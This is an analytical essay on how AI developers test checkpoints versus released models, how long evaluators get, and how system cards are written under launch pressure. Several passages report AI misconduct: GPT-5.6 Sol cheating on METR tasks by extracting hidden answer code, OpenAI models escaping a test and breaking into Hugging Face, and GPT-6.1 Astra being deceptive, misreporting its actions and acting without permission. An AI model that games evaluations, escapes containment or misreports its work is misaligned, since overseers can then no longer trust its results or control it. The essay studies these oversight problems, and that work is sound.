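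Readers of the GPT-5.6 card may have to judge for themselves whether earlier results apply to the released model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual refusals. OpenAI reports that "GPT-5.6 Sol" scored about 9 points higher than GPT-5.5 on one of SecureBio's biology tests. Customers who apply that figure to the model they are using have to assume that little changed between the checkpoints and the release.

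### Taking the highest score of any checkpoint

A more cautious developer runs each test on several checkpoints and keeps the best score. When Anthropic assessed the capabilities of Opus 4.6, it included every score from any checkpoint, with or without safety training.

The result describes a composite model that may not exist, with the biology skills of one checkpoint and the hacking skills of another. In the card's introduction, Anthropic gives the general rule that results refer to the final version. Someone who reads only the introduction could easily mistake a composite score for that of the model customers use. Anthropic states the exception for dangerous capabilities in section 1.2.2, where it adds that some examples of behaviour also come from earlier checkpoints.

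The highest score also tends to be too high. Suppose a developer tests five checkpoints that would each solve 40% of an unlimited supply of similar tasks, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the five scores will on average be about 1.16 standard errors, or 3.5 points, above the true level, so the developer will typically report about 43.5%.

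This error is on the safe side. If the threshold is 42%, the developer has a 77% chance of getting at least one of the five scores above it and adding safeguards that it doesn't need. With a single checkpoint, the chance would be 25%. But if the true level is 44%, the safeguards are necessary. A single test would miss this about a quarter of the time, while all five tests would miss it only about once in a thousand times. When needless safeguards do much less harm than a missed danger, the developer should accept the extra false alarms.

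In practice the errors aren't fully independent, because developers test all the checkpoints on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be unusually hard for this kind of model, all five scores will be too low. The highest score will then overstate the model's ability by less than 3.5 points, and may understate it.

The extra 3.5 points also don't make up for weak elicitation or later training. If a better scaffold would have raised every checkpoint from 40% to 55%, a reported score of 43.5% would still be far too low. If the developer trains the model for another month and its ability rises to 46%, the reported score is also too low. Anthropic reduced the second problem by including the release candidate and by considering trends during training. A developer that stops testing a month before release gets much less protection from the same rule.

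### Relying on a stronger model

A developer can also reuse the assessment of another model. The developer first assesses a strong model thoroughly, then runs quick tests on the new one. If the new model is no more capable than the strong one, the developer applies the strong model's conclusions to it.

Anthropic applied results from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026. It had assessed Mythos Preview with expert red teaming and uplift trials, and concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Because Opus 4.8 seemed weaker, Anthropic ran only automated tests on it. For chemical weapons, it relied on expert testers' findings that Mythos Preview saved time by summarising the scientific literature but sometimes made careless errors that would cause an attempt to fail.

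Anthropic published the two models' scores next to each other. These are some of them:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1, all steps | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2, all steps | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Evading DNA screening, number of pathogens | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences, best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
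| Predicting how well RNA sequences work, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| The same, top 5% of sequences only | −0.029 | 0.214 |

Mythos Preview did better on most of them. It also did better than Opus 4.8 on seven of nine general life sciences tests, tied on one, and did worse on one. But the argument holds only if Opus 4.8 is no better at anything that matters for making weapons. A model that is weaker overall could still be better at one difficult step, and Mythos Preview's assessment would not cover that step.

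Anthropic gives reasons to discount the two results that favour Opus 4.8. In the screening test, a model must design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview took a reasonable approach but was wrongly penalised by the automated grading script. This is plausible, since Mythos Preview did at least as well on four of the test's five criteria and much worse on the other. But if Mythos Preview's score is wrong, the test can't show that it was the stronger model either. Anthropic adds that it doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it gives new models the protections for known weapons by default.

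For the RNA test, Anthropic argues that people designing a sequence would make only the most promising candidates, so the relevant measure is how well a model ranks those. Opus 4.8 did much worse on this measure. The argument makes sense, but Anthropic seems to have added the measure in response to the unfavourable result, so it is weaker evidence than a measure chosen in advance.

Even if Mythos Preview scores higher on every automated test, Opus 4.8 could still be more capable if the testers brought out less of its ability. Red teaming and uplift trials might reveal this, because experts can try new approaches when a model gets stuck, but Anthropic skipped those tests.

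Anthropic had also changed the CB-2 threshold since it assessed Mythos Preview. At that time, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a capable group make a weapon worse than a pandemic like COVID-19. Under the new definition, the model has to replace the rare, world-leading experts such a group would otherwise need. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test seems harder to meet, since a model could help a group a lot without replacing those experts. The change doesn't weaken the argument from Mythos Preview, because a model below the easier threshold is also below the harder one. But showing that Opus 4.8 is below the new threshold would not show that it is below the old one.

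Anthropic used similar reasoning for automated AI research. Opus 4.8 scored between Opus 4.7 and the stronger Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index of general capability, so the company wrote that its conclusions about Mythos Preview "carry over directly" and did not run a new staff survey. In this case, it also had evidence from real work with the final version. From about 5,600 work sessions, it collected examples of mistakes that a competent researcher would not make. In one, Opus 4.8 repeatedly claimed to be monitoring a set of code changes when nothing was running. These examples can't show how often the model makes such mistakes.

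Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.8's capabilities is probably right, because Mythos Preview consistently did better. But that comparison doesn't show how Opus 4.8 behaves or how people use it. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less resistant than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, while anyone could use Opus 4.8, so it also considered the risks that Opus 4.8 might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

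OpenAI used its assessment of one model for others in the same family. To see whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI gave it a lot of computing power and asked it to find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Sol did not produce a working exploit of critical severity against any of the programs in their standard configurations. OpenAI applied this result to Terra and Luna, two smaller models that did worse than Sol on tests such as OpenAI's own capture-the-flag challenges.

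A smaller model isn't always weaker, however. On 60 questions about practical knowledge for making biological weapons, Terra scored higher than Sol once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. The gap could be noise, and OpenAI suspects the test has become too easy to separate its models. For cybersecurity, testing Terra and Luna on a few of the exploit tasks that Sol had failed would have been more reassuring.

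### Testing the release candidate

The developer can avoid most of these arguments by finishing the model before testing it. It tests the version it intends to release, then decides whether to release it. If it finds a problem, it changes the model and tests the new version.

Xu and colleagues describe how the Apertus project tested its release candidates. The safety team tested every candidate by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. For tests that assumed a malicious user, it also used "abliterated" versions, from which it had removed the tendency to refuse. The project gave early access to outside testers, including a Swiss government laboratory for chemical and biological protection and a cybersecurity company. The people who decided on the release received a full report with a recommendation from the head of safety and security.

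An abliterated version is made directly from the candidate, so it should have nearly all of the candidate's knowledge, which may not be true of a helpful-only model made from an earlier checkpoint. But it is not identical to the released model. Removing refusals can damage a model, and if it does, a poor test result may understate what the candidate can do.

The abliterated Apertus models wrote realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but the testers judged that no recipe gave enough information to build a weapon at home or included anything that wasn't already on the web. The tests did not cover making biological and nuclear weapons, which Xu and colleagues considered out of reach for an attacker working at home and less of a concern for a medium-sized model. The candidates refused less often in Serbian, which the testers would have missed if they had tested only in the larger languages.

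Tests of the released version can still miss capabilities that better elicitation would reveal. According to Xu and colleagues, the cybersecurity company found the model of limited use to attackers, partly because it didn't follow output formats reliably enough to automate an attack. A little extra training can fix formatting errors, as in the invented hacking example in an earlier section. Anyone can download Apertus and do that training, so the results hold for the released weights but not necessarily for modified versions.

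The method also fails if the developer changes the model after the tests. The developer can then either test again, which may delay the launch, or argue that the change was too small to matter, which again requires judging two versions equivalent.

### Repeating some tests on both versions

In a paired re-test, the developer tests the earlier version and the released model with the same scaffold and settings. This takes less work than repeating every test, because the developer can limit it to quick, automated tasks. If the released model has improved by more than a preset limit, the developer repeats the slower tests as well.

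OpenAI repeated its automated preparedness evaluations on the launched version of GPT-4.5, and Anthropic compared automated scores to justify using an earlier helpful-only checkpoint of Opus 4.6. Developers can also compare behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had both models write a new final answer to each. The rate of forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while the rate of forbidden answers about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI compared two products, but the same procedure would work for a checkpoint and its release.

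Here is an invented example of a paired re-test. A developer gives 200 hacking tasks to a checkpoint, which solves 60, and to the released model, which solves 70. The released model solves 18 tasks that the checkpoint failed, and fails 8 that the checkpoint solved. The gain is 10 tasks, or 5 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(18 + 8 − 10²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0 to 10 points. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would happen about 1 time in 13. The developer has fairly good evidence that the model improved, and stronger evidence that it did not improve by much more than 10 points on tasks like these.

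The developer can't conclude that the versions are equivalent. Even if 13 results had changed in each direction, the interval would have extended 5 points either way, so the test could have missed a real gain of 5 points. The developer would need about 1,300 tasks to narrow the interval to 2 points either way, assuming the same share of results changed. It should decide before the re-test how large a gain would matter, then choose enough tasks to detect it.

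The developer no longer needs the checkpoint's score on the 200 tasks, because it now has the released model's score. The re-test is useful mainly for judging whether earlier results still hold on tests the developer did not repeat, such as an uplift trial that took several weeks. If the checkpoint fell far short of the dangerous level in that trial, a gain of up to 10 points on hacking tasks is probably no reason to repeat the trial. If the checkpoint was only just below that level, the developer should repeat the trial or add safeguards. The developer has to use judgment, because nobody knows exactly how a gain on short tasks affects the help a model gives people over several weeks.

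The developer also has to assume that the quick tasks would reveal the changes that matter. For Apertus, repeating only the weapons-knowledge test after the last stage of training would have shown a gain of 0.8 points and missed the 12.5-point gain in tool use. A good re-test should include tasks that require tools, leave room for higher scores, and cover refusals separately. It should also use the best available scaffold, since a weak one can hold back both versions equally and hide an improvement.

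Outsiders can run such a comparison on Apertus because the project published a checkpoint from each stage of post-training. For most commercial models, only the developer has both versions.

### What readers need to know

Readers need to know which version produced an earlier result before they can judge whether it applies to the released model. The developer should name every tested version and put that name next to each score. For a helpful-only model, it should also say which checkpoint the model came from. A general rule like the one for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic repeats in the Opus 4.8 card, is not enough, because the exceptions are often the results that matter most for safety.

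A model's name isn't enough to compare test results if the settings differ. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort and 65.4% at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. A reader who didn't know the effort levels could mistake that 10-point gap for the effect of further training.

Developers should also date their versions, tests and corrections. Otherwise, someone comparing two editions of a card might think that the model had changed. OpenAI keeps a dated change log for the Astra card. On September 22, almost three weeks after publication, OpenAI recorded new scores on a set of health questions because the original test had been set up wrongly. Anthropic also keeps a log for Opus 4.6. After a better check for cheating flagged 11 answers in a web-research test, Anthropic reran those problems without the leaked material, and 8 answers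 were still correct.

Finally, the developer should describe what it changed after each test and give both scores for every test it repeated. Suppose it reports that it saved version A on March 3 and finished an uplift trial with it on March 20. It then trained the model in tool use for eight days and released the result as version B on April 6. It repeated 200 hacking tasks and all the refusal tests on B, but not the trial. A reader can see that the trial came before the tool-use training, check how much the hacking score rose, and decide whether the trial result left enough margin for the later training.

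## How much time do evaluators get, and what does a short schedule cost?

Testers usually had between a few days and three weeks with a new model before its release, according to figures published by developers and outside testers. OpenAI's own staff once had only a week to run a model's preparedness evaluations. Some of the most informative tests take longer than that, so a developer with a fixed launch date has to run them on an earlier checkpoint or leave them out.

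### From six months to about a week

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the usual point of comparison. Testers later told the Financial Times they had six months to examine it. They found concerning capabilities only after two months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a copy of a ZDNET article about the newspaper's report. A one-week test might have missed them.

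But the testers did not have a finished model during those six months. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 for safety and ease of use, so the model was probably changing for much of that time. OpenAI also didn't announce its preparedness team until October 2023, and testers of later models could reuse tests that GPT-4's testers had to invent. Some of the later cuts in testing time may therefore have done little to weaken the testing.

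OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the model's preparedness evaluations into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team felt pressured to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

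A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to work. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She also said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

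The team had prepared for the short week by starting practice runs a few weeks before the launch and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback plan was sensible because customers would then have received a version with its own test results.

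In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers "just days" to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, some OpenAI employees and others outside testers. Some testers had less than a week to evaluate the reasoning model o3. One person testing o3 called the approach "a recipe for disaster", quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. The sources blamed the short schedule on competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

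Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

In the same report, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff said it was bad practice to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI later wrote, in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. That partly answers the criticism, but it doesn't show which tests the assessors had time to repeat on the final candidates.

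### How long outside testers have had

The Financial Times figure for o3 did not apply to every tester. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that METR's work took 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. In the survey, OpenAI said the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator was more than two weeks. The anonymous testers may still have been right about their own schedules.

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected access periods from system cards and METR's reports. An AI model did the research and the blogger spot-checked it, so the list is a secondary source. It includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies. These are most of the entries since late 2024:

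| Model and release | Tester | Time | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI, METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | At most 7 days before launch | Anthropic |
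| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |

The table shows no steady decline in testing time after 2024. METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, and had more time with it than with o1-preview. The shortest period, AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6, is also one of the most recent. Many developers don't publish testing periods, so these cases may not be typical, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also reports that outside access rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch.

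In the same survey, Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it gave testers more than three weeks of access but would not name them, and xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests of the model in question.

The length of access also depends on which work one counts. Outside red teamers could use checkpoints of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch, but they worked mostly with unfinished versions. The preparedness evaluations took only a week.

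*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) compares the week that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 to the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The paper also describes the trade-off in giving evaluators longer. If they start 20 business days before launch, the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that they will have tested a different model from the one released. Giving them more time with the final version means delaying the release.

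### What METR could repeat in two weeks

METR's published log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, shows this trade-off in practice. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11 it learned that the second was the final checkpoint. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

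METR managed to repeat its main measurement. It collected all the results in its published report after the bug notice, except those it attributes to an early checkpoint. Those exceptions include some of the slowest work. METR read many failed runs by hand to see whether the model or the task was at fault, and those runs came from an earlier checkpoint. It also hand-graded five attempts at each of two software projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. An early checkpoint made three of the attempts at each project, and the later one made two.

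All ten attempts failed, so the change of version probably didn't affect METR's conclusion. If the early checkpoint had come close to succeeding, two more attempts per project would have been too few to measure an improvement.

### Which tests a short schedule removes

Automated question sets are the easiest tests to fit into a short schedule, because a developer can run many questions at once. Suppose a test has 200 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and four hours per attempt. That is 8,000 hours of work, but running 500 attempts at a time takes only 16 hours. The developer can run the test after training ends, and rerun it if something goes wrong.

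Expert red teaming is slower because people have to study the model's answers and think of new approaches. CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red teaming. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints of GPT-5's reasoning model, with more than 70 experts. A few days may be enough to try known attacks but leave little time to follow up on a surprising result.

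Outside testers also need time to design tests. According to *Expanding External Access*, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't create new evaluations, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed tests. Apollo Research, for example, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26, ten days before Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

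A human uplift trial needs participants, a comparison group and experts to grade the work. The task may take only three days, as in Anthropic's trial with Opus 4.6, but the developer also has to recruit people beforehand and have their plans graded afterwards. It can recruit early, but participants can't start until it has chosen a version of the model for them to use.

To fine-tune a model for elicitation, the developer collects examples of a dangerous task, trains a copy of the model on them and tests the result, often with outside experts. This shows what an attacker with similar data might achieve. OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, but the Financial Times reported in 2025 that it had done so only with older, less capable ones. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o but included no results for fine-tuned versions of newer models.

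Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, praised the original commitment but said that if OpenAI was not following through, "the public deserves to know". OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. A developer might skip these tests for lack of staff or computing power as well as time. But a late change to the model makes the results harder to keep up to date, because the developer has to fine-tune and test a new copy.

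### An example with a fixed launch date

In this invented example, a developer has promised to launch a model on June 30. It stops training at the start of June 23, so the weights are final from then on. It needs June 29 to review the results and decide whether to go ahead. That leaves six days, June 23 to 28, to test the final version. The developer has already recruited everyone it needs and runs the tests in parallel.

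| Test | Days needed | Latest start | Training after the tested checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | 1 | June 28 | None |
| Long tasks with tools, including review of the transcripts | 4 | June 25 | None |
| Expert red teaming | 10 | June 19 | 4 days |
| Fine-tuning for elicitation | 14 | June 15 | 8 days |
| Uplift trial, including grading | 21 | June 8 | 15 days |
| Outside assessment with newly designed tests | 28 | June 1 | 22 days |

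Only the first two tests can run on the final version. If a test takes *t* days and the developer makes its decision *f* days after freezing the model, the tested checkpoint lacks at least the last *t* − *f* days of training. The red team's checkpoint therefore lacks at least the last four days (10 − 6), and the outside assessors' checkpoint lacks at least the last 22.

The schedule also leaves little time to correct mistakes. If the developer discovers a bug on the morning of June 26, it can repeat the automated questions, but repeating the long tasks would take until the end of June 29, which is too late for the decision.

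Dealing with a real danger takes even more time. Suppose the long tasks reveal one on June 26, and the developer trains the model further from June 27 to June 30. It then repeats the first two tests from July 1 to July 4, makes its decision on July 5 and launches on July 6. The launch is six days late even though the developer has not repeated any of the four slower tests. To keep the original date, it would have to release an older version, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-4o if necessary, or rely on safeguards outside the model.

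The developer could instead freeze the model on June 1 and run every test on the final version. It could continue training a copy and put the improvements into its next release. But customers would wait longer for those improvements, and a competitor might offer them first. Alternatively, the developer could keep the June 23 freeze and use a paired re-test to decide which slow tests to repeat.

### Does automation make faster testing as thorough?

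OpenAI's defence is partly right. If two developers run the same automated test with the same number of attempts, the one that finishes in a day gets as much information as the one that takes a month. The faster developer is also more likely to be able to test the final version. In this respect automation improves on the long tests of GPT-4, which covered a model that was still changing.

But people still have to interpret the results. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. An automated monitor checked 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff read those 27 and judged that 14 were actual cheating. Counting the 14 as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Without the human review, METR would have had to count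 all 27 flagged runs as cheating or none of them.

The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, so the test did not depend on an older model. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

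METR would probably have needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, which take time to write, because running the same tasks more times would not have settled how to count the cheating. METR doesn't say how long it had to test Sol, and it doesn't blame the schedule. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

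Automated tests are also limited to the dangers that someone thought of in advance. A developer can repeat last year's hacking tasks in hours, but that won't reveal a new kind of attack that none of the tasks allow. So automation can make some tests faster without any loss, and leave more time for the others if the developer keeps the same schedule. If the developer shortens the schedule instead, the slower tests get cut short.

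### A warning about monitoring

A short schedule can also make the tests less secure. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives about inadequate monitoring of the company's newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The newspaper had seen messages about the exchange, and DT Next also published its report, under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

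The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures in response. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all security reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security, and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

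The report is good evidence that release dates influenced a decision about test security. It doesn't prove that the decision caused the break-in, because it doesn't specify what monitoring the employees wanted or show whether that monitoring would have stopped the models. Better monitoring would at least have given OpenAI a chance to notice sooner. According to OpenAI's account of a later escape, on September 20, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

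### When the schedule gave way

OpenAI did change its plans several times in 2026. In August it delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra, and it twice paused training.

During the 11-day pause that followed the escape on September 20, OpenAI moved its models into more restricted environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. The pause allowed time for security work, but it did not give evaluators 11 extra days, because their work had stopped too.

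Testing had a more direct effect on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On September 28, the company said it had shelved the release after internal tests. Citing a Wall Street Journal article, Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission.

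OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its tests had found. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and safe behaviour, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A different model had escaped on September 20, so OpenAI was not simply reacting to that incident.

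This is strong evidence against the claim that developers always stick to their launch dates. But OpenAI changed its plans after it had found a problem or could no longer rule one out. A rushed test is less likely to find a problem, and so less likely to delay a launch. Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 shows that a developer may go ahead when an outside test is unfinished. Anthropic had other evidence about that model, so the decision may have been reasonable, but it was made without an assessment from Apollo that might have counted against the release.

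Outside assessors who work inside a company throughout development could avoid some of this pressure, because they could design tests before the final version exists and wouldn't have to wait until the last week for access. OpenAI repeated its commitment to such assessors in October 2026, during a dispute over three safety researchers it had fired. The researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with independent safety organisations as they had before. According to the CBS News article *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI answered that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out. The outside assessors will depend on employees who know what has changed in a model and are willing to tell them.

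## What happens when the safety report is written while the model is still changing?

Late changes to a model create work for the people writing its system card as well as for its testers. Anthropic promised in *Model reporting and information sharing*, which dates from the time of Claude 2, to publish a model card with every future release, so the launch date is also the deadline for the card. Nobody can write 200 pages in the last few days before a launch, so the writers start while post-training is still under way.

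### From test runs to publication

A result goes through several steps before it appears in a card. Engineers run the test and check the failures to see whether the model or the test set-up was at fault. Software, another AI model or human experts grade the answers. A team then interprets the scores, for instance by comparing them with a threshold. Someone drafts the passage, colleagues review it, the company's leaders decide whether to release the model, and the company publishes the card. If a new checkpoint arrives along the way, much of this has to happen again:

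| Step | What a new checkpoint requires |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | New runs of every test that the card will report for the new version |
| Check the failures | A fresh look, since the new version may fail for other reasons |
| Grade the answers | New grades, which take human experts much longer than software |
| Interpret the scores | A new judgment if a score moved towards or across a threshold |
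| Draft the text | New figures, and changes to every sentence that depends on them |
| Review the draft | Another reading of the changed passages |
| Decide on the release | Confirmation, or a new decision if a conclusion changed |
| Publish | Nothing, unless the card is already out |

Anthropic planned for some of this repetition with Claude Opus 4.6. Evidence kept coming in after the first report on the model's capabilities and the internal critique of that report, and Anthropic discussed the final results with outside experts. The team that studies automated AI research then issued a final version of the report, and the internal critics commented again.

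Repeating automated tests mostly takes computing power. Anthropic averaged Opus 4.6's SWE-bench Verified score over 25 trials of the 500 problems, or 12,500 attempts, and ran each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 15 times.

Manual work is harder to speed up. During the training of Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026, Anthropic looked for signs of deception and cheating in the model's internal activity. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the system card, the company sampled transcripts, selected those in the top 1% for a relevant signal, grouped similar ones and reviewed them by hand. Software can quickly repeat every step except the manual review.

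Updating the draft can also introduce errors. Suppose a card contains 300 figures for the new model, and the writers have to replace them all after a late checkpoint. If each replacement has a 1% chance of being wrong, they will make three mistakes on average, and there is a 95% chance of at least one. Some of the mistakes will be old figures that nobody replaced, so the card will mix results from two versions of the model. The writers also have to check the text around the figures. If a score falls from 0.62 to 0.59 and the threshold is 0.60, they have to rewrite the sentence about that score, and perhaps also the summary 150 pages earlier.

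### Delay, re-test or report the older version

A company that gets a new checkpoint shortly before launch can delay the release, repeat some of the tests, or publish the results it already has. If it delays, it can report every result for the version that customers will use. If it repeats only the quick tests, the safety report will cover two versions, and the company has to label each result with the version tested. If it publishes the old results, it has to argue that they still apply, as OpenAI did for o1.

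In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI partly avoided the choice by giving outside testers several checkpoints of the new models during the test period and grouping the results together. The testers held conversations that included images, saw unlabeled answers from GPT-4o, o1 and the new models side by side, and chose the least safe one. They generally found the new models safer than o1.

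Combining results from several checkpoints saves repeating the comparison and gives a larger sample, but the result may not describe any one version. Suppose testers judged an early checkpoint of o3 safer than o1 in 50% of comparisons and a late one safer in 70%. With equal numbers of comparisons, the combined figure would be 60%, which would understate the late checkpoint's safety. If the model had become less safe during testing, the combined figure would overstate the late checkpoint's safety.

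Outside assessors of o3 also received the final launch candidates, but in the same card OpenAI describes METR's evaluation as a test of "earlier checkpoints". The results in a card may therefore come from an earlier version even when testers were given the final one.

### How many cards, and how long?

Companies now face this choice more often because they release models more often. The table gives the number of Anthropic's cards, including addenda, and a document that covers two models counts as one card. The figures up to June 2026 come from an unofficial list, systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, and the later ones come from Anthropic's own publications.

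| Year | Cards | Models covered | Average gap between cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 | 6 | 116 days |
| 2025 | 6 | 7 | 55 days |
| 2026, to October 2 | 12 | 14 | About 22 days |

Two of the three documents from 2024 were addenda to the card for Claude 3, so the amount of writing probably grew faster than the number of cards. The gaps between cards also vary a lot. Anthropic published the cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 nine days apart, and the card for Opus 4.8 six weeks later.

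At this rate, work on different cards has to overlap. If a card takes six weeks from the first tests to publication, a company that publishes one every 22 days will have about two in progress at any time. At the 2024 pace, it would have been working on a card only about a third of the time.

OpenAI has also had many reports to write. It published at least five system cards between o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, including those for o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and its deep research tool. That pace is consistent with Roon's remark that rapid progress forced the company to write more of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent documents, four of which were addenda or updates for models that already had cards or belonged to a family that did.

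The cards are also long. The Opus 4.6 card has more than 200 pages, the Mythos Preview card 244, and the Opus 4.7 card 232. Anthropic published the last two, 476 pages in total, within nine days in April 2026. Mowshowitz had finished writing about the Mythos Preview card less than a week before he introduced the Opus 4.7 card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

Page counts overstate the work in a safety report, because much of the text carries over from earlier reports. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic largely kept its descriptions of tests that it had already run on Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.7 card contains an extended staff survey about Mythos Preview. Reusing material leaves more time for new findings, but readers have to notice when a result belongs to another model.

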